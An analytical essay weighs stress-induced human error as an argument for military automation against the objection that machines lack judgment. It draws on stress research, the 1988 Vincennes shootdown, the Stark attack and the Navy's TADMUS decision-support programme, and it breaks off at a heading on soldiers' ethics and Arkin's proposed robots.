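# Human error under stress as an argument for military automation, and the reply that machines lack judgment

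## The two claims and how to compare them

Military automation is the transfer of work from people to machines in armed forces. Some of that work is physical, such as steering a missile, but the dispute is about mental work, such as telling a hostile aircraft from a harmless one, ranking targets, drafting a plan and deciding whether to fire. Software already does some of this mental work in missile defence, counter-drone operations and surveillance. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes commanders who must act on the software's output faster than experience or ordinary procedure allows.

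One common argument for more military automation is that people in combat are frightened, hurried and given more reports than they can read, so they make mistakes that kill. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, recounts such a mistake in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In April 1994, US F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

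### The arguments as premises

Written out, the case for automation runs like this:

1. Acute stress (the short, intense response of body and mind to danger or time pressure) and information overload (more data than a person or team can process in the time available) make people decide worse.
2. Machines do not feel stress, and they process more data in the same time.
3. So armed forces that move decisions from people to machines will make fewer errors.

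The reply has two parts that usually arrive together and need separating. One is a capability objection:

1. Many decisions in war turn on what an ambiguous situation means.
2. Working that out takes a kind of reasoning that machines lack.
3. So moving those decisions to machines will not reduce error, and may add to it.

The other is a comparison objection, and it would hold even if machines reasoned rather well:

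1. Studies of stress compare stressed people with calmer people.
2. They contain no measurement of a machine on the same decisions.
3. So they cannot show that a machine would err less.

The comparison objection is a point of logic, and it holds until someone measures how people and machines compare. A critic who relies on it cannot treat the missing measurement as proof that people are better. The capability objection is a claim about what machines can do at a given date, so it could become false as machines improve.

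The capability objection concerns abduction, which is inference from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. Suppose a lorry stops beside a bridge at night and three men unload long tubes. They could be a rocket crew or a repair gang with drainpipes. An observer reasons abductively by asking why a rocket crew would work under a street lamp, then looking for a detail that would distinguish the two explanations.

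In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people respond to situations with a sensitivity that nobody can write down as rules. If anyone could, they say, engineers would probably have coded it into machines already. In their view, a targeting system might identify enemy combatants but miss the circumstances that raise doubt about attacking them.

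The argument about rules looks weaker than its conclusion. The systems that Wood and Rebera discuss learn from data, and nobody wrote down what they learned either, which is a large part of why Wood and Rebera call them opaque. So the fact that nobody can codify a skill does not show that machines cannot acquire it. It does mean that people have to test a machine for the skill, because they cannot confirm it by reading the code.

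Cummings offers testable evidence. In her example, an image classifier, a program that learns from examples to label pictures, mislabeled a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they were in unusual poses. A bus on its side is rare in traffic but common on a battlefield. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for this difference between the conditions of training and use. Her example is from 2019 and doesn't show how the vision systems of 2026 perform, but each new system needs the same test.

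### What stress damages and what it spares

Premise 1 of the case for automation is broadly right, though the laboratory effects are smaller and less consistent than the argument suggests. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies, with 2,486 participants, that used stressors such as painful cold or performing in front of judges. Stress reduced working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that puts the average stressed person at the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking, fell by 0.3 standard deviations, though only six studies tested it. Stressed people were also somewhat worse at ignoring distractions.

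Stressed participants were better at holding back an automatic response, with an effect size of about 0.3. This fits poorly with the idea that frightened operators fire too soon, although pressing a button in a laboratory is very different from pulling a trigger. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, disputed the finding, arguing that the analysis had put several tasks in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research.

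When the memory task was light, stress made almost no difference (0.05, which could be chance). When the task was heavy, the loss was 0.3. Although fear and overload can occur separately, stress seems to harm memory mainly in people whose memory is already full. Harsher stressors also did more harm. Few laboratories can ethically induce anything close to the fear of combat, so the averages may understate the harm in combat.

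The evidence that stress makes people less flexible has become more mixed. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that stress chemicals weaken connections in the prefrontal cortex, the brain region behind planning and control of attention, so that habit takes over from deliberate choice. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) tested for that shift in two experiments with 129 people and did not find it. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports a brief improvement. Stress may make people less flexible on average, but that does not reliably predict its effect on a particular task.

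Paramedics resemble soldiers more than most laboratory volunteers do. LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, put 22 of them through a calm and a stressful simulated emergency. Observers rated their overall performance lower in the stressful one. The paramedics also wrote more false details into their patient reports after the stressful scenario than after the calm one, but did not leave out more. Their scores on a checklist of specific actions did not differ significantly. With only 22 people, that is weak evidence that stress did not impair the drilled steps, but it agrees with what practitioners describe. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency clinicians in the United States, who spoke of tunnel vision and of "falling to the level of training".

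People under heavy load also communicate worse. They miss radio messages, and colleagues who have taken in different facts may not realize it until their actions clash, as happened with the two controllers over Iraq. *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care* (2025) reviews, among other studies, a trial in which anaesthetists ran a simulated resuscitation with and without outside stressors. They scored significantly lower on non-technical skills, which include teamwork and decision-making, when the stressors were present.

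Stress does not always impair performance. *Heart rate, anxiety and performance of residents* (2014) cites a study of first-year surgical trainees in which moderate stress helped them perform technical procedures. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whether people think they can meet the demand. Those who think they can tend to focus, while those who think they can't tend to lose memory and overall organisation.

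This pattern complicates the case for automation. Stress largely spares rehearsed steps, which are also the work that engineers find easiest to automate. It damages a person's overall grasp of a situation, which is roughly where machines are weak, according to the capability objection. The human failures that make automation attractive therefore cluster in the tasks where machine competence most needs proof.

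### When expertise can be trusted

Some people decide well under these pressures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust such people. The two came from opposing camps and expected to disagree.

Klein studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that, when short of time, they usually considered only one option. He and his colleagues had expected them to compare perhaps two. The commanders recognised the fire as a familiar type, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If it worked they ordered it, and if it had a flaw they adjusted it. They moved to the next most plausible action only when they could not easily repair the first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and researchers have since found it in military command too. On this account,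 hurry need not ruin an expert's decision, because the expert's usual method is already fast. Klein and like-minded researchers also studied failure, and their movement took shape after the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Kahneman's formative experience gave him less reason to trust experts. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. He called this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity. His later research on biases, the systematic errors that mental shortcuts produce, led him to expect that a simple formula would often beat an expert.

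The two agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. The person's confidence is poor evidence that either condition is met.

War meets these conditions only in part. Kahneman and Klein class it with poker, as an activity that is uncertain but regular enough for skill to improve the odds of success. Adequate feedback is harder to get. An air-defence crew can practise on thousands of simulated radar tracks without ever seeing the unusual one that matters, and a crew that fires on the wrong aircraft may find out late or not at all. Expertise also varies between jobs that could easily exist in the same headquarters. An older review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found real skill in test pilots and photo interpreters,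 but poor performance in intelligence analysts.

Advocates of automation cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of their advantage came from consistency, since a formula gives the same weak cue the same weight every time and a person does not. This is the best evidence that machines can judge better than people, but it has little to do with stress, because the clinicians were not under fire.

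Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to win clearly in two quite different settings: where cues are so weak and noisy that people apply them erratically, and where everything is so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. They also list what a formula needs before anyone should rely on it:

- confidence that it uses the right variables
- an outcome that someone can measure reliably
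- a body of similar past cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

An enemy works hard to defeat that last requirement.

### Who decides, and how fast

"Moving decisions to machines" covers several arrangements, and they leave people with very different jobs.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | Where stress can still enter |
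|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Gathers, ranks or recommends | Makes the decision | The decision itself |
| Approval (human in the loop) | Prepares an action and waits | Approves or refuses each action | The approval, above all a hurried one |
| Supervision (human on the loop) | Acts unless a person stops it | Watches and can intervene | Noticing a fault in time |
| Full autonomy | Selects and attacks targets once active | Chooses when, where and against what to activate it | The choice to activate |

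A decision support system belongs in the first row and an autonomous weapon in the last, though a person may still watch an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. A person in or on the loop does not necessarily have control. Wood and Rebera note that the person may understand the system badly, may be physically too slow to intervene, or may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Kahneman and Klein consider human supervision necessary but warn that it is hard to keep up, because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Experiments with false machine advice have measured automation bias.

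According to research that Hou and colleagues summarise, people rely more on an AI system's suggestion when they have little time to look at the case before seeing it, while enough time afterwards reduces blind acceptance. Premise 1 of the case for automation therefore also counts against a favourite remedy of its critics, approval by an officer, because stress can impair the officer's decision as well as the pilot's.

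Automating the last step of a strike does not correct mistakes people made earlier. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings traces the error to coordinates from the Central Intelligence Agency, faulty maps and a review that failed to catch the mistake. A fully autonomous weapon with the same coordinates would have hit the embassy too. Acute stress in the cockpit explains little of this error, because teams plan strikes on fixed targets days or weeks ahead.

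Speed and decision quality are separate reasons to automate, though advocates often conflate them. Cummings points out that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. People often cannot respond in time to an incoming rocket, and where the realistic alternative is no response, a machine can be worth having even if it performs worse than a careful human. For a target that will still be there next week, deciding sooner gains little, so the machine has to decide better. Some of the time pressure also comes from automation itself. Mackiewicz warns that AI-enabled systems may accelerate crises and leave fewer chances for de-escalation.

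### What the law asks of a decision

An attack can be unlawful even when the machine or the person has identified the target correctly. Three rules of the law of war come up throughout the debate. Distinction means attacking only military targets, never civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, which can mean using another weapon, waiting, or calling off the attack.

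Distinction comes closest to a task that engineers can score, because investigators can often establish afterwards whether a building was a barracks or a clinic. Proportionality judgments can't be checked this way, because they weigh unlike things against each other and reasonable officers disagree about them. Precautions depend heavily on time. If a machine saves ten minutes, the commander decides whether the staff spend them on more checks or on another target.

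*Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, asks which decisions call for human judgement because machines should not make them, even if they could. Error rates cannot answer that question. Someone who thinks that killing requires a responsible human decision will not change their mind because a machine tested well. The stress argument is about error, so whether it succeeds depends on the evidence about error.

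### A worked comparison

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show what a fair comparison needs. Suppose a stressed person errs in 10% of all cases. A machine errs in 2% of familiar cases, those that resemble its training, and in 50% of unfamiliar ones. Let *u* be the share of cases that are unfamiliar. The machine's overall error rate is then

0.02 × (1 − *u*) + 0.50 × *u* = 0.02 + 0.48*u*

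The machine's error rate equals the person's 10% when *u*, the share of unfamiliar cases, is 0.08 / 0.48, or one sixth. The machine makes fewer errors than the person only when fewer than one case in six is unfamiliar. Out of 1,000 cases, the person makes 100 errors, while the machine makes 44 if 50 of the cases are unfamiliar and 164 if 300 are.

Both sides can be right about their own evidence. The person is impaired by stress, and the machine is five times as reliable on familiar cases but very unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Resolving the dispute depends on knowing *u*, the share of unfamiliar cases, which cannot be learned from the psychology of stress or from a test on familiar cases. That share is also unstable, since a peacetime exercise may contain few unfamiliar cases and the first week of a war a great many, including some the enemy has arranged.

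The human error rate can change too. If rest, training or a clearer display cut the person's errors to 6%, the break-even point would fall to one in twelve. Supporting the person is therefore a realistic alternative to replacing them, at least in principle. *Impact of a Mobile App on Paramedics' Perceived and Physiologic Stress Response* (2021) found that, in a simulated child resuscitation, paramedics who used an app to prepare drugs reported 27% less stress than those who used conventional methods. Lower reported stress doesn't establish that people make fewer errors, but anyone who argues for automation because people err under stress should compare the machine with a well-supported person as well as a struggling one.

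The sum also gives every error equal weight. A force that considers destroying an airliner worse than missing a real missile, or the reverse, needs a separate rate for each.

A person and a machine working together are a third option, and the figures above do not determine how well they would do. At the break-even point, 600 cases would include 500 familiar and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the person and the machine would each make 60 errors working alone. If the person follows the machine in familiar cases and overrules it in unfamiliar ones, the pair makes 20 errors, 10 from the machine and 10 from the person. If the person always follows the machine, the pair makes 60. If the person overrules the machine in familiar cases and follows it in unfamiliar ones, the pair makes 100, which is worse than either alone. A real crew's results would depend on whether its members can tell a familiar case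 from an unfamiliar one in the seconds they have, and only a test of the crew and the machine together can measure that.

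## The USS Vincennes and the study of decisions under stress

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can follow many aircraft at once. The system's tapes survived, so investigators could compare its data with what the crew remembered seeing.

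The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) sets out the comparison. It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attached reviews. Both defended the captain's decision to fire, but they disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had mattered.

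### Seven minutes

US warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Early that morning the frigate Elmer Montgomery watched thirteen Iranian gunboats gather near merchant ships, and a senior commander sent Vincennes north to investigate. At 06:15 GMT the cruiser's helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired on it. The two warships closed in, got permission to shoot, and opened fire at 06:43.

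Captain Will Rogers was still fighting the boats four minutes later, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters, and its normal route took it towards the two ships. The table compares the Aegis record with the crew's actions and reports. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
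|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Contact at 47 miles, sending a code that civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The first radio warning goes out |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two guns jams |
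| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the contact may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin to reach Rogers late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Rogers turns the firing key |

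Two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship, and killed everyone on board. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. During that time the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and the turn threw books and loose equipment across the combat information center, where the crew reads the sensors and controls the weapons.

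Vincennes and the frigate Sides sent nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international frequency, because he was climbing away from the airport and had to talk to two sets of controllers. Even if the pilot heard a warning, he might not have known it was for him. Fogarty proposed that future warnings quote the code the aircraft was transmitting.

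### Two false reports

The crew believed that the aircraft was sending a military code and descending. The tapes contradict both beliefs, and the errors seem to have had different causes.

The code came from a system called identification friend or foe, in which a ship sends a radio query and equipment on the aircraft replies. Airliners and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis recorded a single Mode III code, 6760, from Flight 655 throughout its flight. The identification supervisor nevertheless reported Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

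The operator may really have seen a military reply. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, and he kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The unit that showed him the replies picked them up from a set distance and direction, which did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved the setting by hand. While the airliner flew towards the ship, the unit was still set to Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The weather that morning was trapping radio waves near the sea's surface and carrying them unusually far.

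A calm operator could have made this mistake. A colleague queried the contact again and received only a Mode III reply, but the label "F-14" stayed on the large screen in front of the captain.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed reports about air contacts over an internal voice circuit. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, he began to report that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

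Several others also remembered a low aircraft, and the figure of 7,800 feet recurs in their testimony. According to the tapes, the aircraft passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck. Fogarty concluded that one of the supervisors had remembered this figure but placed it before the launch. The paramedics LeBlanc and colleagues tested made similar errors, adding false details to their reports after a stressful scenario.

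### The finding on stress

Because the tapes and the testimony differed, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The report calls the distortion "scenario fulfilment", which means reading new data as confirming the situation one already expects.

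The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. Once the supervisor reported an F-14, the aircraft's silence and its course towards the ship seemed to fit that report. The coordinator then reported what an attacking fighter might do next. He thought the officer supervising him was weak, so he used every gap on the circuit to repeat his warning, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

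Crist reached this diagnosis by elimination. He reasoned that the coordinator's screen must have shown a climb, so the reported descent must have come from the coordinator's state of mind. Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out the range and others took it for altitude, or that he mixed up the two numbers himself.

Some of the testimony fits fairly well with the coordinator having misread range as altitude. He reported that the aircraft was falling about 1,000 feet per mile, and he remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. An approaching aircraft's range always decreases, so someone who reads miles as thousands of feet will see a dive of exactly 1,000 feet per mile. Stress makes such a slip more likely, and expectation helps explain why nobody caught it. But if this is what happened, a clearer screen might have prevented the mistake even under the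 same stress.

A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argued in 1989 that Fogarty had understated the role of stress, and compared the case with one off Gela, Sicily, on 11 July 1943, when Allied gunners who had been under air attack all day fired on 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers. They destroyed 23 planes, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing. The writer concluded that the gunners saw what they expected to see. The example supports scenario fulfilment, but it doesn't show whether fear or expectation led to the mistake, because the air raids had caused both. Some units had also never received the message that friendly aircraft were coming.

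Sides is a better comparison because its crew, about 18 miles from Vincennes, watched the same airliner without being in the gun battle. They read its altitude correctly as about 11,000 feet, and two of them remembered identifying it as a regular passenger flight. Their captain judged it harmless, but his problem was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He reasoned partly that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, so he may have been right without realising that it was an airliner.

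### Rival explanations

Dotterway (1992) concluded in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. Dotterway compared the Aegis data statistically with the witnesses' recollections and interviewed Rogers. The results supported Rogers's account that the crew confused two aircraft because of a problem with track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to contacts. Dotterway attributed the confusion mainly to a lack of "negative feedback", meaning checks that would have corrected an error before it spread.

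The timeline in the Fogarty report shows how such confusion could have started. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Several people later remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis never recorded it above about 385.

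That match is suggestive, but it may be chance, and one five-second look does not show that the coordinator was reading the wrong track. Fogarty rejected a track-number problem because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have typed in the old number. Dotterway's statistics don't settle the matter either, because they rely on the recollections of people who had since learned what they had shot down, and at least one of them remembered a figure from after the launch as coming before it.

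Dotterway's explanation is also compatible with stress as a cause, because a missing check lets an error through whatever caused it. The adviser's failure to look at his readout shows both problems, since he was under great pressure and the crew's procedures did not make him look.

The display design made checking harder. The four large screens used by the captain and his advisers could not show live altitude. It appeared only as a number on individual consoles, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to remember the previous number and compare. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended showing the vital data on the large screens. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider making the identification unit follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also correctly judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the design required frightened people to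 remember earlier altitude readings.

Rogers had caused some of his own difficulties before the airliner took off. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an officer who had not completed his qualification in charge of the ship's air-warfare team. The adviser beside him also had to handle radio reports to the task force about both the sea battle and the air picture. Crist thought this arrangement had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain, though he considered it a sound decision at the time.

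Captain Rogers also chose to fight the gunboats, with his superiors' permission. Fogarty found the choice justified because the boats had fired on the helicopter and were closing on the ships. But the fight took up most of Rogers's attention and gave him a reason to see any approaching aircraft as part of the battle.

Stress therefore explains part of the case, probably including how quickly a false report spread, but not the false code or the missing altitude display.

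### Whether an automatic system would have held fire

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers. This is the best evidence in the report for giving machines more authority, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin later cited scenario fulfilment in his argument for armed robots. But Fogarty was imagining a person with accurate data, and an automatic launcher would also have needed a rule for interpreting the data.

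Aegis could not supply the missing fact. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, and its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on radar. The outcome would have depended on the rule:

- A rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came within 10 miles and ignored warnings would have destroyed Flight 655.
- A rule to spare any aircraft that was climbing and sending only a civilian code would have saved it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes and followed airline routes, however, so an attacker could have exploited the rule.
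- Fogarty himself proposed telling Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the proposal, and Flight 655 would have failed the test.

Even correct altitude data did not settle whether Flight 655 was a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a greater concern. Aircraft in between are hard to classify, and Flight 655 spent its last two minutes there.

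Some decisions are limited by mental resources, because a person cannot hold or process everything, and others by data, because the sensors do not provide the answer. Automation can help a great deal with the first kind. On the Vincennes, it would have kept the altitude correct and kept a record that the contact had never sent Mode II to the main system, but it could not have made an airliner reply or identified who was flying the aircraft.

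A system that learned from past cases would also have needed someone to decide which group of cases Flight 655 belonged to. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A system trained on challenged aircraft would have learned that they were nearly always military. But more than 1,000 commercial flights passed over the same waters each week.

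Many of the clues Rogers relied on fit either an attacking fighter or an airliner. A fighter on an attack run would probably ignore warnings, and a busy airline pilot might never hear them. A fighter would fly towards the ship, and so would an airliner if the ship lay under its route. The two reports that pointed most clearly to a fighter, the military code and the descent, were wrong.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about what would have happened if someone had corrected the crew's errors. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the altitude reports had settled the decision, because they began only 20 to 30 seconds before it. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

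If Crowe was right, better perception would not have saved the airliner, and a machine unaffected by stress would also have fired if it followed the same rule, whereas on Crist's account accurate information might have been enough to prevent the shooting. I think Crist has the better case. The tapes cannot prove it, but Rogers's conduct at 20 miles supports it.

Rogers's adviser wanted to fire at that point, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. He was still waiting for evidence, so new information could have led him either to fire or to hold fire.

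### The opposite error on the USS Stark

Rogers knew the danger of waiting too long to fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark, which did not shoot back. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to Hunt and Arevalo (2022), writing for the Navy's history office. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) also gives 37 deaths, and counts 29 in the initial explosion and fire, including two sailors lost at sea. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly mistakenly give 27 deaths.

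According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a US radar aircraft warned the USS Stark about the approaching jet at 20:00 local time, about an hour before the attack. MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a blog post from a company that sells jet flights, puts the first missile launch at 21:07 and the ship's first radio challenge a minute later, as the pilot fired again. The post also states that the ship's automatic anti-missile gun was on standby.

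Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that the combat system could have defended the Stark "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. His team accused the captain of "laxness". Overload does not seem to be the main explanation, since the crew had a long warning and no battle to distract them.

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire a year later. The revised rules let captains fire on weaker evidence but gave them no better way to identify an airliner. This made them less likely to miss an attacker and more likely to hit an innocent aircraft.

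The Stark case also shows where automatic fire is easier to justify. A missile skimming towards a ship is plainly a weapon, and the crew has only seconds to stop it. Unlike a long-range missile system, an automatic gun whose settings exclude ordinary aircraft does not have to work out whether its target is an airliner. Sensors can still misclassify a target, as they did when US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

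### TADMUS

The two disasters led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to improve crews' training and tools. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its early trials, in which ten teams worked at six linked computer stations that simulated the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser.

Each team spent about an hour and a half on orientation and training, then worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers varied the workload by changing the number of aircraft and ships that needed attention. They varied the ambiguity by, for example, giving friendly and hostile countries the same equipment or having an aircraft approach without answering warnings. The aircraft eventually flew away, so no team learned whether it had been right to worry.

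Expert observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall situation (33 cases), followed by failing to act on messages from teammates (21). Teams were slow to detect or respond to an important contact 15 times. Only four errors involved a warning that was premature or at the wrong level. Most of the trouble came from people acting late or not at all, as one would expect from overload.

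Of the 33 cases of losing track, 18 came from a single scenario, so the situation mattered as well as the general level of pressure. Some early errors also came from unfamiliarity with the laboratory equipment, since teams improved as they got used to it. Because the observers scored the process rather than the outcome, the trials do not measure how often a stressed crew would fire on an airliner.

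The teams also made an error that is relevant to Dotterway's account. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft in messages and orders when they meant a hostile one. Trained crews can therefore confuse two aircraft in this way, though this doesn't show that the crew of the Vincennes did.

Few teams tried everything they could to discover a pilot's intentions. Only one changed its own ship's course to see whether the approaching aircraft would follow. Some pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but mostly as a step towards shooting. Fogarty had noted that airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar, so a crew learns nothing from an airliner's failure to react.

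Hutchins and Kowalski decided to focus later experiments on the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight. Because the quality of the support teams had varied so much, they planned to fill the other four posts with trained research staff. This makes it easier to measure how a new display affects the two decision-makers. But it also leaves out much of what went wrong on Vincennes, where the false reports came from the support team.

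### A display that shows its reasons

The programme's main tool was a decision support system for those two officers. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six parts:

- a summary of the selected aircraft's current position, course, speed and altitude, with the system's own assessment of whether it is a threat
- a graph of how those values have changed, with the ranges of both sides' weapons
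- a timeline of the actions that the ship's orders require, showing when each becomes possible and when it will be too late
- a list of the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, with the assumptions needed to accept either conclusion
- a comparison between the aircraft and typical threats and non-threats
- a ranked list of the contacts that need attention

Several of these features address a specific failure on Vincennes. The graph would have shown Flight 655's altitude as a rising line, so nobody would have had to remember earlier readings. The list of evidence works against scenario fulfilment by keeping facts that contradict the expected scenario in view. For Flight 655, it might have shown the climb and the civilian code as evidence against a fighter, and the aircraft's silence and course as evidence for one. An officer who still identified it as a fighter would have had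 to accept explicitly that a fighter was climbing towards its target while posing as an airliner.

However, the system depends on its inputs. If the false Mode II reply had entered it as a fact about Flight 655, the display would have shown the error as evidence of a threat. The system's assessment could also encourage automation bias, although the officer can check it against the listed reasons.

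Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved experienced officers' decisions in a 1996 evaluation by Kelly, Hutchins and Morrison. Their summary does not give the number of officers, the comparison used or the size of the improvement, so it supports the claim that better displays help but does not show how many errors they prevent. The evaluators had also helped design the system, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

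One practical benefit was that a captain could move a cursor to see details of an aircraft's radar, without asking the operator who monitored it. On Vincennes, the internal circuits were so crowded that people struggled to pass information. Looking up these details directly would have left more room on the circuits for important reports and given the captain a way to check them.

The Navy's response also included training. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some practice targets would fly like airliners and send civilian codes while close to simulated attackers. Such exercises address the feedback problem that Kahneman and Klein identified, because a crew can make the rare mistake in practice and find out immediately. Crist suggested a programme to measure how peak workload and stress affect crews and to build those effects into battle simulations.

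TADMUS left the decision to fire with the officers. Its designers chose not to build a display that would simply issue an order, citing research in which people understood a situation more accurately when a display showed them its state. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage an aircraft, and the designers kept it available for every contact.

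## Soldiers' ethics under stress and the proposal for robots that obey the law of war

The crew of the Vincennes believed they were firing at a fighter. Soldiers also harm people they know to be civilians, and anger and exhaustion are more likely causes of this than a misread screen. To remedy both failures, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed armed robots that check each attack against the law of war before they fire. Part of his evidence came from a survey of American troops in Iraq.

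### What the troops reported

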